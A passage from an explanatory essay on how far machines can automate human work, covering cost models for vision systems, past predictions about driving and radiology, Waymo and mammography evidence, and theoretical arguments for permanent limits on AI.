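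Changing any single assumption about costs raised the share of visual work worth automating from 23% to at most 33%, and a system twice as valuable as a worker would raise it to 30%. With bare-bones costs for every task, it reached only 49%. The main obstacle is that visual work is scattered in small amounts across many firms. If one system could do each task for the entire economy, the share would rise to 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that this would happen soon, because suppliers would have to win over many firms, some of which would not want to share their data.

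They also estimated that if systems became 50% cheaper every year, half of visual work would be worth automating by 2026. At 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary of the research by some of the same team, automation first disrupts the tasks that are already worth automating, then slows until new business models or large falls in cost make the others worth automating too.

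These figures depend on some uncertain inputs. About 40% of the tasks require accuracy above 95%, and Svanberg and colleagues had to extrapolate the cost of systems that accurate because they had no data on it. They also considered only systems that fully replace a person at a task. Their most dated assumption is that nearly every task needs its own fine-tuning project. They thought general models were unlikely to displace specialised ones because the makers of general models would lack data on many jobs, such as identifying a manufacturer's own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. They may still be right about private data. But Church got a general-purpose model to read a blurry scan of Marmont's letter without an engineering project, and where this is possible, much of the fixed cost disappears.

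Li and colleagues added the option of automating part of a task. The first improvements in a system's accuracy are relatively cheap and the last are very expensive, so a firm may do best to buy a moderately good system and keep people for the cases it cannot handle. With a small amount of training, a system could replace 80% of the labour of sorting items into two categories, but only 35% of the labour of sorting them into 500. With more training, the figures rose to 91% and 75%.

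Airport security screeners and zoologists both do visual work, but screeners mostly have to tell apart a handful of things, while zoologists may have to identify more than 250 kinds of animal. If the firms in each industry shared systems, automation would be worthwhile for about 24% of screeners' working time, almost all of it through full automation, and for about 6% of zoologists' time, all of it through partial automation.

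For firms that build their own systems, Li and colleagues estimate that 10.8% of pay for visual work is worth automating, less than half the earlier figure. The two teams modelled costs and accuracy differently, so the lower figure does not mean that vision systems have become less worthwhile. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that keeping people for part of a task is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a step towards full automation.

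Their other figures limit that conclusion. Measured by pay, 99.6% of visual work would be worth automating if one system served the whole economy, 95.8% fully and only 3.8% partly. Whether people keep part of a task therefore depends heavily on how many firms can share the cost of a machine, which nobody could learn by studying the task alone.

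## How did past predictions about the limits of automation turn out?

Economists often used driving as an example of a task that computers could not do. In 2003 Autor and colleagues argued that computers could not drive in city traffic because nobody could turn the seeing and steering it requires into programmable rules. A year later two of those colleagues, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, described the harder case of a bakery truck turning left across oncoming traffic in their book *The New Division of Labor*. Susskind quotes their view that the turn involves so many factors that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

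In *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, Naughton quotes more of Levy and Murnane's reasoning, which is that a driver has to estimate the size and position of everything in view, from oncoming cars to a traffic policeman, and how likely each is to be a hazard. They made an exception for highly structured situations and wrote only about what was difficult "at present". Naughton admits that he too would have thought computers couldn't drive safely in a crowded city.

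### Driving in 2026

Susskind writes that a type of driverless car appeared in 2005 but had little autonomy. Google began its project in 2009. The company's founders chose ten hundred-mile routes around San Francisco Bay, and a trip counted only if the person in the driver's seat never took the wheel or touched the brakes. The engineers took a year and a half to complete all ten. Even then, their leader, Sebastian Thrun, estimated that the car could drive only about 50,000 miles of freeway on its own without a major mistake.

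The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were also in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

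Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. This is the closest figure to a test of the left turn, but it covers every kind of collision between vehicles at an intersection, and a car could lower it by choosing routes with fewer left turns. Still, it would be hard to provide half a million rides a week in cities like Los Angeles without making many left turns.

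Waymo has a stake in these numbers, and the human crash rate is partly an estimate. The company takes it from police records and raises it because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and scrapes too minor for a person to report, it found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The reduction in all crashes that a person would normally report to the police was 68% overall, 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo publishes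 its driverless mileage.

The human rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways, where its cars have had problems. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It paused freeway rides nationwide after incidents in May 2026 and gradually resumed them from late July. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a car tried to drive around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

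Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. It again stopped all driverless freeway rides, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It also issued a recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). Its service on city streets continued.

So machines now drive in city traffic, which the economists thought was out of reach, while the ban applies to roads that have no oncoming traffic to turn across. Remote staff can still help when a car has a problem, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" rather than autonomous. IIHS classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. No car yet meets the Level 5 standard of driving under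 all conditions.

### Handwriting, restaurants and birds

Economists named other tasks on similar grounds, and Susskind collected several of these predictions:

| Date and task | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003: reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque | Machines now read cheques, and by 2018 a phone app could scan handwritten equations and solve them |
| 2013: taking orders and waiting at tables | Later that year, two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay |
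| 2013: personal care | In Japan, a therapeutic toy seal called Paro and a robot called Pepper took on some of the work of caring for old people |
| 2015: naming a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse | An app that names birds came out later that year |

Only the handwriting prediction failed completely. Customers can order and pay on a tablet, but restaurants still employ people to carry the food. The bird app needs a photograph, and a fleeting glimpse of a bird is too short to take one.

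The evidence against the prediction about personal care is the weakest. A toy seal may comfort someone, but it can't wash or dress them. Susskind also cites an estimate that the market for nursing-care robots would grow 25-fold between 2015 and 2035, but this is only a forecast.

The 2003 paper also observed that very few computer programs could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. That has changed considerably, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show.

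### How the tasks came within reach

Learning from examples explains the handwriting and bird examples, but machines also did some tasks differently from people. Google's car measured its surroundings with lasers, which work in the dark. Naughton retells an engineer's story of a night drive when the car slowed for no apparent reason. The engineer suspected a bug, then noticed a deer walking along the side of the road.

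In other cases, people changed the surroundings to suit the machine. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, had described this possibility in 1960. Autor and colleagues summarise his point as saying that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. The more people fix in advance, the less a machine has to adapt. For example, a restaurant tablet doesn't have to understand "the fish, but without the sauce" in a noisy room, as a waiter does, because the customer picks from a list.

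Similarly, the detailed maps that guided Google's car made city streets more like the highly structured situations that Levy and Murnane had excluded from their prediction, without altering any roads. Levy and Murnane's wording was therefore more accurate than the lesson most readers drew from it, that people would continue to do the driving. But they had not allowed for someone adding the structure to an ordinary street.

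A machine that relies on prepared surroundings needs them to stay as people prepared them, or it has to detect when they change. A map made in advance cannot show a lane that a construction crew closed overnight, for example, or detect an emergency vehicle. Before Waymo's cars may return to California's freeways, the company has to show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

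### Who reads the mammogram?

In 2003, Autor and colleagues also classified medical diagnosis as a nonroutine task. They expected computers to help people with such tasks rather than replace them, and breast cancer screening has partly confirmed this.

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program first sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read each low-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

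| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of those found then or in the next two years | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. An interim analysis had found that it also cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, the average fell from two per scan to about 1.1.

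The third row is less certain. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but the trial's margin of error runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial does show that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, which is what the researchers set out to test. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Some of the other extra cancers found by screening might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Later rounds of screening should help to distinguish between these cases.

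Radiologists still made the decisions, since at least one read every scan. Gommers said, correctly, that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, but the trial did not test this, because no group had its scans read by AI alone. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. Within those limits, it is a clear case of partial automation, since the program replaced nearly half of the radiologists' reading and helped them with the rest.

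### Predictions that promised too much

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake about the same kind of work when he said at a 2016 conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most. He based this on the recent success in recognising images with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

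The ten years ended in 2026. The United States has about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016, but still has too few. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room in 2016, separates Hinton's forecast about a task from his advice about a profession. The forecast was that AI would take over diagnosis from images, a subject Hinton knew well. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do. Diagnosis takes only about a third of their time, and they spend more time supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching.

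Even the forecast about the task has come only partly true. In 2025 most AI programs for radiology still looked for a single condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. Better software would not remove some other barriers. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Demand for scans has also grown, partly because AI tools have made them cheaper and faster. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now admits he focused too narrowly on image analysis.

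Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, also drew conclusions about whole occupations from tasks. In 2013 they estimated that advances in machine learning and robotics put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes the main objection to this estimate, which is that Frey and Osborne rated each of 702 occupations as a whole. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead looked at the tasks within occupations, and estimated that between 9% and 14% of jobs were at high risk across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

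Researchers can reach such different estimates for the same technology because they count jobs differently. Suppose 20 of 100 bookkeepers spend nearly all their time entering figures, which a machine can do, while the other 80 spend half their time advising clients, which it can't. A researcher who labels bookkeeping a high-risk occupation counts all 100 jobs, while one who counts only people whose own work is mostly automatable counts 20.

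Both estimates were about what machines could do, although people often misread the 47% as a forecast of unemployment. Employers may not find it worthwhile to use those machines. The "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too early to call the higher figure a failure. But the later estimate fits what happened to radiologists better, because it allows for a machine that can do part of a job.

Simon made the most sweeping forecast, writing in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a person can do. He had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he expected progress to continue. In 1999, fourteen years after his deadline, the computer scientist Patrick Winston wrote that reasoning programs "still exhibit little or no common sense", as quoted by Autor and colleagues. Machines in 2026 can do much of the intellectual work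 Simon had in mind, but they still cannot drive in all conditions or do most of the physical work of a nurse, so his observation about controlled surroundings has held up much better than his twenty-year forecast.

### What can a list of failed predictions show?

People tend to remember predictions that failed. Susskind chose his examples to show that economists had underestimated machines, while people who quote Hinton usually want to show that AI researchers overestimate them. Suppose experts name 100 tasks as beyond machines, and machines learn to do ten of them over the next twenty years. Most articles will be about those ten, since a task that machines still can't do is not news. Readers may conclude that such predictions nearly always fail, even though 90 of the 100 held.

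Correct predictions are easy to overlook for the same reason. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker forecast that automation would require "tremendous numbers" of highly trained people to plan, build and maintain the new systems, rather than make human labour superfluous. Autor and colleagues quote this forecast because it fits the shift towards nonroutine work that they found from the 1970s onwards. To learn how often experts are right, someone would have to check every prediction in a full list made in advance.

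Selective memory of failed predictions matters less when a prediction allows no exceptions. One driverless taxi in San Francisco refutes the claim that no machine can do a task whose rules people cannot state, however carefully a critic picked the example. But the taxi doesn't show that machines will overcome the remaining limits, or how soon. The date when the prediction about driving failed also depends on the standard. It could be 2005, when an early driverless car appeared, or 2020, when the public could ride in one. If the standard is driving anywhere in any conditions, the prediction has not failed yet.

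Gans draws a more hopeful conclusion from the radiologists. Their work seemed especially exposed to AI, so he takes their continued employment as an imperfect but very informative sign that AI will not displace people in other jobs either. This inference is weak because displacement depends on more than exposure to AI. Demand for radiologists' work was also rising, they had many other duties, and a payment rule requires a physician. A freelance translator whose clients want only the finished text may have none of these protections.

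## Are there tasks that no machine could do?

Economists who expected people to keep driving and reading handwriting were mostly writing about the machines of their day. Others have argued for limits that no later invention could remove. A sound argument of this kind might apply to every method a computer could use, or only to one, such as following written rules or learning from examples. Other limits depend on what people will accept from a machine, however well it performs.

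### A problem that no program can solve

The clearest permanent limit comes from mathematics, and it goes back to a paper Turing published in 1936. The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has written a program, Checker, that always gives the right answer.
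2. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input. Contrary uses Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text. If Checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. The programmer now gives Contrary its own text. If Checker's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.

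Checker is wrong about Contrary either way, so Checker cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how Checker works or who wrote it, so it applies to trained networks as well as hand-written programs.

Because the halting problem is undecidable, no single procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine can still be right about a great many programs, especially if it may also answer "don't know". For example, a program that adds two numbers and prints the result obviously stops, and one that counts upwards without end obviously doesn't.

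Nobody has shown that people are any better than machines at telling whether a given program will ever stop. A program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem by trying every combination of whole numbers in turn. It would never stop, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that.

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people have an advantage over machines. Their argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls the "mathematical objection", starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a machine proves statements by following a consistent set of rules rich enough to include arithmetic, there is always a true statement that the rules cannot prove, roughly "these rules cannot prove this statement". A person can see that this statement is true, so for any such machine, there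 is apparently something a person can do that it cannot.

Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. A person can see that Gödel's statement is true only if they know that the rules are consistent, and for a complicated set of rules it may be that nobody knows this. People also have similar limits. For example, Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true.

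The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a machine's blind spot might have little effect on anything else it does. And if people solve such problems by some means that computers lack, engineers might be able to build it into a machine. Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose thinks human thought may be a computational process in some sense, though not one that present kinds of computer could carry out. His argument, if sound, would therefore limit those computers rather than all possible machines. The halting problem does limit every method a computer could use, but nobody has found a job that people can do and that the halting problem prevents machines from doing.

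### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Guerzhoy sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they involve and found that many are about learning. According to these arguments, a computer could in principle produce human-level language, but a model could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most precise argument of this kind. It presents a theorem that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, *n*. For example, doubling *n* from 50 to 100 multiplies *n*² by four but 2ⁿ by about a quadrillion.

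They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has advantages that no real engineer has. Ingenia can draw examples at will, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program of the permitted length certainly exists. The program only has to satisfy

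P(its choice is one a person might make) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(*n*)

where |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that people might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, so that a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. If situations take 100 digits to describe and the margin is 1/*n*, the program has to succeed only 2% of the time. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program reliably.

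The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a supply of strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and knows that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect one would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, very likely none would. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

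Like other results of this type, the theorem depends on widely believed but unproved assumptions. One is that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual tests but goes wrong in a vast number of situations. They extend this conclusion to separate abilities such as language and reasoning, and argue that building a mind piece by piece would not get round the theorem.

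Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof switches to different data. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof runs it on whatever strings Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and these may have nothing to do with people. Human behaviour is highly structured. Records of people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but leaves open whether one could learn human behaviour.

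Guerzhoy also showed that the same proof leads to false conclusions. The mathematics doesn't require the data to be human behaviour, so the proof would apply equally to photographs labelled with what they show. Learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, would then be intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. By the same proof, even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

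This reply defeats the proof but doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved the opposite. Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with pencil and paper, and a learner that never sees the secret key could not predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this would be an odd reason to call a machine less than human. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to account for learning methods that happen to suit their data, as one design of neural network suits photographs.

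The dispute has not moved much since. Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest repeated the original claim in a preprint from the same year, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, without answering him. They wrote that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" (artificial general intelligence) through machine learning. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quotes van Rooij making the same claim in June.

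Guerzhoy has added an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or human beings are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument is a good reason to doubt that human-level language is beyond every physical process. It is weaker against the theorem about Ingenia, because evolution did not work from a collection of examples of human behaviour.

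Even if the theorem were sound, it would keep few jobs from being automated. Van Rooij and Guest accept in a footnote to their preprint that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", and much paid work, such as checking a scan for signs of cancer, fits that description. A machine can also do a task without behaving as people do. Deep Blue didn't choose its moves as Kasparov did, and a proof that passes Lean's checks is correct whether or not a mathematician would have written it that way. So the theorem would limit only one method, learning to behave like people from examples of what they do.

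### Skill without rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when most programs consisted of rules that people had written. He argued that beginners at chess or driving follow rules, but experts respond to the whole situation at once. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that this response "must depend almost entirely on intuition". Dreyfus's claim is stronger than Polanyi's remark about tacit knowledge. A clever interviewer might still work out the rules that experts follow but cannot state, whereas programmers who try to write down experts' rules are bound to fail if experts follow none.

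Dreyfus's argument has held up well as a claim about written rules. People never did write down how to recognise a scrawled 7. But the argument doesn't apply in the same way to a trained network, which has no list of rules for the skill either. Every multiplication in the network follows the rules of arithmetic, but those rules contain nothing about handwriting. Similarly, the cells in an expert's brain obey the laws of physics, and Dreyfus did not think this turned expertise into rule-following.

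Dreyfus also thought that people's sense of what matters in a situation comes from having a body and living among other people. This part of his case does apply to learned systems. A language model may have trained on thousands of descriptions of riding a bicycle, but it has never ridden one. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, writing that practical intelligence operates below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever supply the training data for it.

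But training data don't have to come from what people can report. A camera or a pressure sensor records how a hand grips a cup whether or not the person is aware of the grip. A robot arm that learns from rewards can also collect data from its own attempts. Collecting enough data for a nurse's work may be slow and expensive, but that is a practical obstacle. If Dreyfus is right, there is a permanent limit on what machines can do with written rules, and perhaps on what they can learn from text alone, but a machine with sensors and a body could use other methods.

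### Can anyone model an open-ended world?

Landgrebe and Smith also make a more general argument about all computer programs. They say that computers can only run mathematical models, while human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, in which the parts affect one another, the context matters, and the range of possible states keeps changing. Mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes. They conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

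The technical part of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, which looks like a gain of 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100 and plays two rounds ends up with $225, $90, $90 or $36. The average is $110.25, yet three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while a typical player has about 52 cents.

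Machine learning depends on a similar match between past and future. A low error rate in training reliably predicts later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that for human behaviour they never do, so good test results don't guarantee good performance in the future. A system can do perfectly well and then fail when conditions change, as the coin agent did when someone moved the coin.

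They also answer two theoretical objections. The first relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. They reply that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a powerful enough computer could simulate it. They accept that the brain is physical but reply that nobody could obtain the equations for it or measure the starting state of its about 10²⁶ particles. Both replies are fair, and they show that neither objection proves that general machine intelligence is achievable.

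Peters's gamble shows why the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is weak. Nobody can predict the tosses, but a very simple program can still play well by staking only a quarter of its money each round. A win then multiplies its money by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9, so one of each increases the total by 1.25%. The gamble is far simpler than a real complex system, as Landgrebe and Smith warn, but it is their own example of a non-ergodic process, and a program can play it well without a model that predicts what will happen.

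How good a model has to be depends on the task. City traffic is part of the open-ended world that Landgrebe and Smith describe, and nobody has a complete model of it, yet Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The cars that drove into a closed freeway lane fit Landgrebe and Smith's argument better, because the road had changed. But people also make mistakes when a road changes, and a machine doesn't have to be perfect to replace them.

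Landgrebe and Smith say that people respond adequately to such processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. If so, people, at least, don't need a complete mathematical model to respond adequately. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a machine has only models to work with. But a partial model could be good enough for the work, and they accept that partial models exist, including language models.

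They devote much of their article to flaws in the tests that developers use to show progress, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. They admit that these flaws do not prove their thesis. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words or symbols absent from their training data. The proof about invariant subspaces, which came out two months after their article, is hard to reconcile with this prediction, since nobody had written such a proof before.

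A forum essay, *The Limits of Automation*, makes a more modest version of this claim. It accepts that, with enough labelled examples, machines can imitate any task whose solution people already know, and it places the limit at "the frontier of the new", where there is nothing to copy. On this view, no particular task stays beyond machines forever, because people discover how to do something new and machines then take it over. This describes imitation well, but reinforcement learning can reward a result that nobody has produced before. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, by contrast, the limit applies to every method a computer could use, but it is a limit on general intelligence, so machines could still do many separate tasks.

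### When the task requires a person

A motorcycle can cover 100 metres faster than any sprinter, but it cannot win the Olympic 100 metres, because the event is a contest between people. A machine that crosses the line first has not done the task, and better engineering would not change that. Similarly, the world chess title is closed to computers, and people still compete for it long after Deep Blue's victory.

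This limit depends on what people choose to count as the task, and they can choose differently for different jobs in the same place. In 2025 the Wimbledon tennis championships replaced their line judges with an electronic system. Spectators want accurate line calls and mostly don't mind whether a person or a machine makes them, but they come to watch people play.

One way to find such tasks is to ask whether the result would keep its value if people learned that a machine had produced it. A bus timetable would, but a letter of condolence would lose much of its value if the reader found out that a friend had used a language model to write it. Care work includes both kinds of task. Some patients might be glad to have a machine lift them out of bed, but few people would want one to take their place beside a dying parent.

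In other cases the law requires a person. A program might predict exactly how a citizen would vote, but its prediction would not count as a vote. British law lets some voters appoint a proxy, who must also be a person with the right to vote. A witness in an American federal court must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth, and can go to prison for lying. Lawyers can use a machine's records as evidence, but the machine cannot take an oath that exposes it to punishment.

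Anyone can check in advance whether a law, a rule or a customer requires a person to do a task. That makes the requirement a usable criterion, even though it may look like the old tautology because a task that requires a human is closed to machines by definition. Legislators could change the law to let software vote, but until they do, a ballot that a machine casts on its own account doesn't count, however good the machine's judgement.

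Preferences protect human work less reliably than laws do. Someone who would rather have a human carer may accept a robot if the human costs five times as much or if no human is available. A legal requirement can also leave people with very little of the work. If insurers insist on a physician's final reading of a scan, a hurried physician could sign the report after spending only a few seconds approving a program's reading. A witness would find it harder to rely on a program in this way, because a lawyer can ask what they saw.

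## Does a list of automatable tasks fix how far automation can go?

Laws and customers can prevent machines from doing particular tasks. Estimating how far automation could go in a whole economy also requires adding up the tasks. Economists usually treat work as a list of tasks, mark the ones machines can do, and ask what happens as the marked share grows.

### The task model

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe making a shirt as a set of tasks: designing the shirt, spinning the yarn, weaving and dyeing the cloth, and handling the accounts, transport and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task.

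Their model orders tasks by people's advantage over machines, from smallest to largest. The range runs from *N* − 1 to *N*, so its length is always 1. Machines can do the tasks up to a threshold, *I*, and only people can do those above it. Automation raises *I*. New tasks raise *N*, and each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom.

Suppose firms use machines wherever they can, and each task receives a fixed share of total spending. People's share of income is then simply *N* − *I*:

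| | *N* | *I* | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| After some automation | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| After some new tasks as well | 1.1 | 0.5 | 60% |

In this model, automation lowers people's share of the value of output but not necessarily their total pay, because it also makes production cheaper. If the value of output rises from 100 to 130 as *I* goes from 0.4 to 0.5, total pay rises from 60 to 65. If output rises only to 110, pay falls to 55. Acemoglu and Restrepo think pay is especially likely to fall when a machine is only slightly better than the cheap labour it replaces.

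In *The Race Between Machine and Man*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) introduce the threshold below which machines can do a task "by assuming that there exists *I*", rather than deriving it from the model. The model does not explain why one task lies below the threshold and another above it. Even for tasks below it, firms use machines only if capital is cheap enough compared with wages.

In the full version of the model, research pushes up both *I* and *N*. If capital stays cheap enough relative to wages, machines end up doing every task, so the limit on automation at any given moment may not last. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result with a threshold that rises as data accumulate. Depending on conditions, the economy in that model ends up partly or fully automated. Full automation takes a very long time because people's share of tasks shrinks ever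 more slowly. For example, people might do 40% of tasks after 10 years, 20% after 20 years, 10% after 40 and 5% after 80.

The economist Wassily Leontief once compared workers to the horses that engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks. This is another assumption, but it has some historical support. American employment grew by 17.5% between 1980 and 2007. Occupations with new job titles grew faster than others, and this difference accounts for about half of the increase. In 2000, about 70% of software developers had job titles that counted as new.

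Despite this record, people may not be better than machines at the next new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention automated detection as a new task in which capital has the advantage. They also estimate that in the three decades before their 2019 paper, automation displaced American workers faster than in earlier decades, while new tasks appeared more slowly.

### What exposure scores measure

To apply the model to real jobs, researchers need to know which tasks machines can do. The best-known attempt for language models comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They used O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs without lowering the quality of the result. Human raters and GPT-4 sorted the work into three classes:

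- E0: AI would not halve the time.
- E1: a language model could halve it on its own.
- E2: a language model could halve it only with additional software.

An occupation's *exposure score* depends on how much weight E2 tasks get. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its score is 20% if E2 tasks count for nothing, 40% if they count half, and 60% if they count fully. Eloundou and colleagues preferred to count them half. By the human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With added software, the figure was up to 49%.

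A task can be exposed to AI without being automatable. If AI halves the time a lawyer takes to draft a contract, the lawyer is still drafting it, and the exposure scores don't distinguish such help from replacement. Eloundou and colleagues called their 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They also noticed that barbers scored as fairly exposed because the method ignored how important each task was to the occupation. Their most serious doubt was whether anyone can break an occupation down completely into tasks. If not, they wrote, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

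Later researchers often used the scores without these warnings, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AI Exposure Scores*. Several teams have since tested how much the results depend on how they are measured.

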